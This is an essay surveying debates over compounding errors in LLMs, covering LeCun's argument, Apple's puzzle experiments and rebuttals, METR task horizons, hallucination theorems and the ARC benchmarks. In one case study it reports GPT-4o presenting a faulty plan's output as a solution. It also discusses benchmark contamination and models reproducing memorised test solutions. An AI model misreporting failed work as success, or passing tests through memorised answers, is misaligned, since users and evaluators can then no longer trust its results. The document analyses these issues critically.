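The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that no later step can repair an earlier one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes a similar reply. A model that reasons in writing can notice and correct its own wrong answer, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

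LeCun could answer that e should count only the errors from which no recovery is possible. On that definition, "seven, no, eight" contains no error. But then there is no reason to expect e to stay constant. Suppose the chance of a fatal error is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The chance of never making one is then more than 1/2, however long the answer. Real models may not follow this pattern, but it shows that a risk at every step doesn't make failure certain. LeCun's argument also requires that the risk not fall too fast, which only measurements of particular systems can establish.

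Someone can also correct errors from outside. Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of moves wrong, and we ask it for each move three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has a probability of at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. With ten disks, this raises the chance of a perfect solution from about one in 29,000 to about 74 per cent, for three times the cost. But the calculation requires the three answers to be independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time, voting achieves nothing.

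### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment on this question. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules, and whose every move a program could check. They used the Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
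- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

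The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored almost nothing beyond a certain size. Reasoning models began to collapse on the Towers of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, on Checker Jumping at four checkers a side (24 moves) and on River Crossing at three pairs (11 moves). They also wrote less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

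Compounding errors alone would explain some of this. R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, so that score corresponds to an error on about one move in 150. At that rate, R1 would solve only about 3 per cent of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one success in 25 attempts. Its collapse at nine disks is therefore not evidence that it had reached a special limit on reasoning.

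Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, but with twelve disks it went wrong before move 50. It nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, e depends heavily on how familiar the problem is, and the number of steps is a poor predictor of success.

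Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and the models still collapsed at about the same points. For the Towers of Hanoi, this is good evidence that they were failing to carry out a method rather than to find one. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping, because the algorithm there was to try moves and back up when they failed, so the model still had to search for the solution.

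### The rebuttals

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the experiment. Lawsen correctly objected that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version, explaining only that needing a bigger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure". They pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

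Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for at most twelve disks. But Lawsen admits in his corrected text that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes one model's explanation that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Choosing to stop can't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found early in many solutions.

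Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. A model that can do this has learned the method, perhaps from textbooks, but may still be unable to carry out the steps without running code. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, let models run their programs. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". When it could run code, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. It tested its first plan in a simulation, found that it failed and replaced it. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, ran a faulty plan on the same puzzle and presented the result as a solution. This is only a case study, but o4-mini corrected its own error, which LeCun's formula doesn't account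 for.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools defeat the purpose of the test, much as software would in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They are right if the question is what a model can work out in text alone. But someone asking whether AI can do long pieces of work has no reason to exclude tools.

#### A replication and Marcus's replies

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found evidence for each side. To avoid the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Towers of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth in legal but pointless loops.

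The results for River Crossing were very different. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. The larger puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the pairs can repeat this until everyone is across. That takes 197 crossings, so the result shows that a model can produce a long sequence of steps without an error when every step is easy.

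The Towers of Hanoi result counts against Lawsen's explanation, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think it also reveals a weakness in the model's reasoning. But splitting the work into short requests doesn't correct mistakes, so a model with an error rate of around 1 per cent would fail at eight disks anyway.

Gary Marcus took the Apple study as strong support for his own view of LLMs. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he pointed out that Herbert Simon's programs had solved the Towers of Hanoi in 1957. He expected critics to say that people also fail at eight disks, and answered that people fail for lack of memory, while a machine has gigabytes of it. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he granted that output limits might matter for the largest puzzles, but not at eight disks, where the models had already failed. He welcomed the models' ability to solve the puzzles by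 writing code, because code is symbolic and he has long argued that neural networks need symbols. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper that people can't stop talking about*, he dismissed Lawsen's comment as an error-ridden joke. The comment did begin as a joke and contain mathematical errors, but its point about the impossible puzzles was sound.

Marcus was right about eight disks. His argument about memory is less convincing, because an LLM can't use a computer's gigabytes to keep track of the disks. It has to reconstruct their position from the text it has written so far. He also concedes a good deal in his point about code. If an LLM can write the program it needs, run it and read the result, then the combination he wants already exists, and the remaining dispute is over how much credit the LLM deserves. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven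 Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), cared only whether LLMs were useful now, not whether they would lead to AGI.

### How errors build up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and no error is recoverable, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

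H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it can manage about 693 steps with the same odds. Because errors compound, an improvement that would look negligible on a test of single steps lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

They then tested real models on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it was given one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly every model got the first turn right. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

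Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the errors were not independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. This is probably because a model trained to continue text will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models could keep going for longer, but they were at least as prone to this effect.

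Reasoning models' mistakes did not make them more likely to make further ones. When models had to do all the steps in a single turn, DeepSeek's V3 failed at four steps without writing out its reasoning, while its reasoning model, R1, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. LeCun's assumption that errors are independent therefore understated the problem for ordinary LLMs, whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, but his conclusion was too pessimistic about models that reason first. Adding numbers is a very simple task, though, and these results don't show how long a model could keep up a subtle argument.

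### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used correction from outside to solve the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to an LLM for every move. The LLM sees only what it needs for that move, so earlier mistakes and irrelevant text can't distract it. MAKER discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

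pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million decisions. The chance of any error in 1,048,575 moves is then about 1 per cent. MAKER completed them all correctly using a small model with no special training in reasoning.

This refutes the claim that a system built from an unreliable LLM must fail at long tasks. But the LLM did only part of the work. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what a step was, and gave the model a rule for choosing the next one. For an even number of disks, the rule is to move the smallest disk one peg round, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. The LLM worked out each move and the resulting position, but an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the winning position to the next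 request. Most long tasks don't come with such a rule, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system might divide up a task itself.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this condition fails on some moves in Checker Jumping. They gave models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. On most moves the models almost never went wrong, but on a few they made the same mistake more than half the time. If a model picks the right move only 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of settling on the right move to about 23 per cent. Each request shows the model only the current position, so it cannot detect the mistake later in the game.

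Their remedy, also called LEAD, is to look ahead. The system prompts the model for the next move several times. If the answers differ, it has the model write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and then takes votes from these longer sequences. A bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which the model may then detect. With 12 checkers a side, o4-mini succeeded 16 per cent of the time with voting alone and 56 per cent with LEAD. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves.

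Different models had trouble with different moves, so these were not simply the hardest moves in the puzzle. A vote among different models' answers might therefore work better than a vote among repeated answers from one model. Average accuracy can also mislead, because a model that always fails at one step will never finish the puzzle, even if it gets the other 322 right.

### METR's task horizons

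Puzzles are weak evidence of how errors build up in ordinary work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with tasks that are mostly about software. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance at a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

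METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

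The philosopher Toby Ord connected these results with LeCun's formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that METR's early data fitted a simple model quite well. In this model, an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would take to do the task. If the model is right, the length of task a system can do 80 per cent of the time is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and the length it can do 99 per cent of the time is about one seventieth. A system with a 16-hour horizon would therefore complete 14-minute tasks 99 per cent of the time.

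So the formula has roughly the right form, and it matters to people who need reliable work. But on Ord's model, the increase in task length from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours implies that the chance of failure per minute fell more than 270-fold in three years. LeCun had conceded that training could reduce e. The claim that LLMs are doomed holds only if e stops falling while tasks are still too short to matter, and METR's figures show no sign of that yet.

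Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to METR's scale in 2025, arguing that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine, and that success at software tasks doesn't predict success elsewhere. The Apple results support the first point, since models found an 11-move puzzle harder than one with 31 moves. METR's tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, because most have to be scored automatically. When METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects, 38 per cent of its attempts passed the automatic tests, but METR judged none of them ready to use without further work. METR's trial of developer productivity in early 2025 also found less practical benefit than such scores suggested. These are good reasons not to assume that a model rated at "16 hours" can do any office job of that length, but they don't account for the improvement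 on a consistent set of tasks.

### Theorems about hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Two theoretical papers seem to show that every LLM must sometimes hallucinate, and so that e can never reach zero. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a diagonal argument, the kind of reasoning behind Gödel's theorem. They list all possible LLMs and all possible questions, each in order. Then they define an imaginary world in which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from both of the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions in that world.

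The proof is valid, but it would apply to any computer program that always gives an answer. It also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about questions people ask, since Xu and colleagues chose the correct answers so that the models would get them wrong. As with the Ingenia theorem, a result about some possible data needn't hold for the data we have.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't reliably tell them apart will make errors when it writes. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues adapt an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many errors to expect. If many of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and no pattern would let a model work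 them out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

This lower limit applies to models that match the statistics of their training text and answer anyway. A model can avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know, so Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. They blame its persistence partly on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under those rules, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday does better to guess, because it then has a one in 365 chance of earning a point instead of no chance. They propose taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per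 cent confident.

A model that makes errors may still be useful if its errors can be caught. Suppose a model finds a correct proof only once in ten attempts, and a program rejects every incorrect one. The user then gets a correct proof after ten attempts on average, and never has to read a false one. Meyerson and colleagues point out that computer memory works on a similar principle, with error-correcting codes that let programmers act as if individual bits never flipped, though they sometimes do. The error rate matters much more where checking is slow or impossible, as with a claim about an obscure historical event.

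### LeCun's world models

LeCun has not withdrawn the argument. At a New York University seminar in September 2025 he again said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He left Meta around the end of that year to build his alternative at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. In September 2026 Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* still quoted him as calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He does think they are useful. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him saying that people can build a whole ecosystem of applications around LLMs, but that they lack essential components of human-level intelligence.

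His alternative is a machine that plans with a world model, which predicts the next state of the machine's surroundings from their present state and a possible action. The machine uses the model to predict where several sequences of actions would lead, scores each outcome and chooses the best sequence. It then carries out the first action, observes the actual result and plans again.

LeCun proposes training such a model with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. JEPA turns each scene into a more abstract summary and learns to predict the summary of what comes next. This avoids the computation that a program predicting video pixel by pixel wastes on unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) was trained this way on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan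 how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a laboratory that was not in its training data. This is progress on physical tasks, but it is still far from general intelligence.

LeCun also favours energy-based models, which give a whole answer a single score (its energy) instead of committing to one token after another. Such a model can go back and change an early word that turns out badly. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains the drawback. An autoregressive model turns its scores into probabilities by adding up the scores of all possible next tokens, perhaps 50,000 of them. To do the same for whole answers of 100 tokens, an energy-based model would have to add up the scores of 50,000 to the power 100 possible answers. No computer can do that, so researchers have to use other methods.

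Errors compound in world models too. If a model's predictions are slightly wrong, a plan that depends on a hundred of them in a row will be badly wrong. LeCun's design handles this by repeatedly observing the world and correcting its plan. An LLM does something similar when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again, so the formula gives little reason to prefer his design. A better reason would be that LLMs predict the effects of actions too poorly to use the feedback they get.

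*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. The researchers invented a game called FLUX and described its rules in ordinary language. Programs trained in an exact simulator of the game won about 79 per cent of the time, while LLMs working from text won about 11 per cent. The LLMs also made invalid moves and lost track of the position. But the trained programs had practised the game and the LLMs had not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a world model. The researchers also built their simulator from the written rules, so for this game at least, the text contained everything a world model needed.

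## ARC, a test built to measure what memorisation cannot do

The programs that won at FLUX had practised the game, while the LLMs were playing it for the first time. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that any measure of intelligence has to account for such differences. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thought skill alone proves little, because developers can build knowledge into a program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or give it enormous amounts of practice. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime, and could still only play Go.

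In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it learns from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. If two systems become equally good at the same tasks, but one needed a hundredth of the priors and experience, it counts as 100 times as intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. He therefore proposed a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1.

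### An ARC task

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to four, and one unpaired grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. In one public task, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that any black area the lines completely enclose is yellow. Someone who notices this can colour in the last grid within a minute.

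The solver must get the grid's size and every cell right, and has only two or three attempts. A grid can measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and one that large has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible answers, far too many to guess. The tasks require no language or school subjects. They rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together.

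Chollet expected larger models to make little progress on the test because each task has its own rule and the organisers keep some tasks secret. A larger model trained on more data will have learned more rules, but it still has to infer a new one from three examples. For several years he seemed to be right. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored about 5 per cent in 2024. Two people who tried the secret tasks solved 97 and 98 per cent of them, though online workers averaged about 64 per cent on a public set.

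ARC-AGI-1 also had a weakness. In a 2020 contest, the best program scored about 20 per cent by trying large numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, and all the entries together solved about half the tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop in 2024 to run such contests, concluded that this method could solve a large fraction of the tasks and that those tasks were of little use for measuring general intelligence.

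### From o3 to the second version

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, OpenAI's second major reasoning model. It scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. With 172 times as much computing power it scored 87.5 per cent, which ARC Prize estimated cost thousands of dollars per task. Chollet noted that a person would do a task for about $5. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public training tasks, which was permitted. Critics thought this made the result less impressive, but the tasks in the test followed different rules from those in the training set.

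A year later the cost had fallen, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for less than $12 a task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that difference matters as much as the score.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its grids look like those in the first version, but the tasks often combine several rules or make one rule depend on another, and the designers removed tasks that a program could solve just by trying many operations. In trials with more than 400 people, each task was solved by at least two people, and the average participant got about 60 per cent right. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3 per cent in May. By November the winner of the annual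 contest had reached 24 per cent at 20 cents a task, and in December GPT-5.2 Pro reached about 54 per cent. In July 2026, 16 months after the test's release, ARC Prize reported scores of 92.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 90.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

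These percentages do not mean the share of games that a model wins. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took with the number a person needed, and the score is

(human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second best of ten people playing for the first time. The ratio is squared to penalise trial and error, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves does not lower the score.

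ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as a human, so any level it completed would earn at least 4 per cent. The best score at the launch was 0.37 per cent (0.5 per cent after a revision in April), so even the best model must have left most levels unfinished. The models were therefore failing to understand the games, not just using too many actions.

Progress was slow for three months and then very fast. In July, Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. He wrote that Sol's score was terrible compared with people's but about 20 times better than GPT-5.5's, and that on this trend models would master the test by the end of the year. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra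 scored 62.7 per cent.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote the rules it discovered in a compressed notation of its own and used them to keep track of the game and plan its moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this extraordinarily vindicating for his long campaign for symbolic world models.

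This doesn't establish that Astra is more intelligent than those people by Chollet's 2019 definition. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system uses actions within a game, but the definition also takes into account everything the system learned before it started playing. OpenAI trained Astra on vastly more data than any person has read, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar games it had practised. The ARC tests try to control for experience by using new tasks, but how well that works depends on how new the tasks are to the system being tested.

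### One model, two scores

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score for Astra, 99.9 per cent, using the same games and model but a different harness. The reasoning effort was also set to high instead of maximum, but that explains little of the gap, because Astra scored 98.6 per cent at maximum effort with the second harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the second, called the Provider Adapter, the model's private reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

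Someone playing under the Standard harness is like a detective who loses his memory every few minutes and has only his notebook. He may have written that the left switch opens the door, but not the four other explanations he ruled out, so he has to work through them again, which takes time and sometimes leads to a different answer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, on the cases Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098.

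The argument about which harness is fair had begun in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly because the official software discarded its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 7.8 per cent to 38.3. That is nearly a fivefold gain, whereas OpenAI claimed a threefold one, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. Chollet largely accepted the objection. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that the results state the settings and the cost.

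His distinction is a good one. Before the launch, researchers working with Duke University had given Claude Opus 4.6 a harness written for a particular game. The model scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one, because the programmers had supplied the understanding of the game. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about any game and preserves what the model has worked out, so TNW's headline gives the harness too much credit. The 99.9 per cent score is the relevant figure for judging whether a system that companies can buy today can learn these games. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since each company's adapter works differently. TNW is right that many reports, including its own, misled readers by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

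Later models have repeated the pattern. The table combines results from ARC Prize with the Standard scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

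Not every recent model can do this. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently a different ability from finding the examples oneself.

### What changed Chollet's mind

When Chollet started ARC Prize in June 2024, he thought progress towards AGI had stalled and that LLMs mostly retrieved and reapplied patterns they had memorised. After o3's result that December, he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

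He argued that scaling up GPT-4 could not have produced o3's breakthrough, because GPT-4 had no way to combine its knowledge into a new procedure for a new problem. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning as it answered, perhaps with another model judging which were promising. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm the details. Some of its staff described o3 more simply, as an LLM that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

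A comparison from early 2025 supports him on the main point. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, did not write out reasoning before answering and scored about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The much smaller o3-mini did reason first and scored about 35 per cent. The later test, ARC-AGI-2, does not require a large model either. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7 per cent on a public leaderboard for the test, about 12 times o3's score. But such a network can't do anything else, so it is a much less plausible step towards general intelligence than an LLM.

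But scale and reasoning are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Reasoning models start as large LLMs, and companies have since spent heavily on scaling up the training that teaches them to reason. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW. It could still try things and build on what had happened earlier in the game, so it was adapting to something new, but apparently without deliberating much before each move. Perhaps Astra had already learned in training some of what o3 had to work out at great expense.

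Some months before o3, Chollet had said that a system would need to adapt while answering, and had pointed to a contest entry that adjusted its own weights on each task's examples as a step in that direction. He therefore deserves more credit than a critic who claims only after a success that it used a different method from the one he had criticised. But he underestimated how fast progress would be. By December 2025, ARC Prize ranked reasoning systems with the invention of LLMs, though it still thought AGI needed new ideas. In September 2026, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and that he was bringing his AGI forecast forward.

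### Do benchmark scores mislead?

Sceptics who have not revised their views often answer results like these by attacking benchmarks in general. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, collect the evidence for this reply, and some of it is damaging. In one experiment on contamination, researchers took multiple-choice questions from well-known tests, hid one of the wrong answers, and asked models to supply it. Some commercial models could. Knowing the subject would not be enough to tell them which wrong answer the test had used, so they had most likely seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

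The most important case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change a program so that it passes tests the model can't see. By early 2026 the best scores were around 80 per cent, and companies cited them in almost every launch. OpenAI then stopped reporting its scores. Its auditors had found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, because the problems and solutions were on the web.

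OpenAI's auditors also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. A test might require a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentions. Rejecting correct answers makes scores too low, though Landgrebe and Smith treat these faults as further evidence that scores overstate what models can do. The faulty problems come to about 82 of the 500. If none of them accepted a correct solution, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84 per cent, and models at 80 per cent would have had little left to gain without such knowledge. Because one fault raises scores and the other lowers them, the scores are hard to interpret, but they don't show that the models were bad at programming.

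Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, whose designers made it harder to contaminate. They report that leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They fairly warn that its tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination can't account for the whole gap. But by the time they published this, in October 2026, leading models were scoring about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro too. Anyone who treats the 23 per cent as models' real ability has to explain that rise.

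Part of the explanation may be that SWE-bench Pro has faults too. An OpenAI audit found that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. If no honest solution could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed 70 per cent. Scores of about 80 per cent imply either that many of the broken tasks can still be passed, perhaps because their tests are too lenient, or that models have learned what the hidden tests require. The audit is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but the faults can't explain the whole rise from 23 per cent. Even if every broken task had counted as an undeserved success, models would still have solved at least 50 of the 70 sound tasks in every hundred.

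Landgrebe and Smith's broadest objection is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart had noticed that statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them for control. AI companies can distort a score without cheating on individual questions. Some tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. If a company submits ten equally good versions, luck alone will put the highest score, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above their true level.

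Developers can train models for the ARC tests too. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published examples of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing any of the secret ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before making a move, but did worse than the older model on another game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though his results can't show whether Anthropic did that. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

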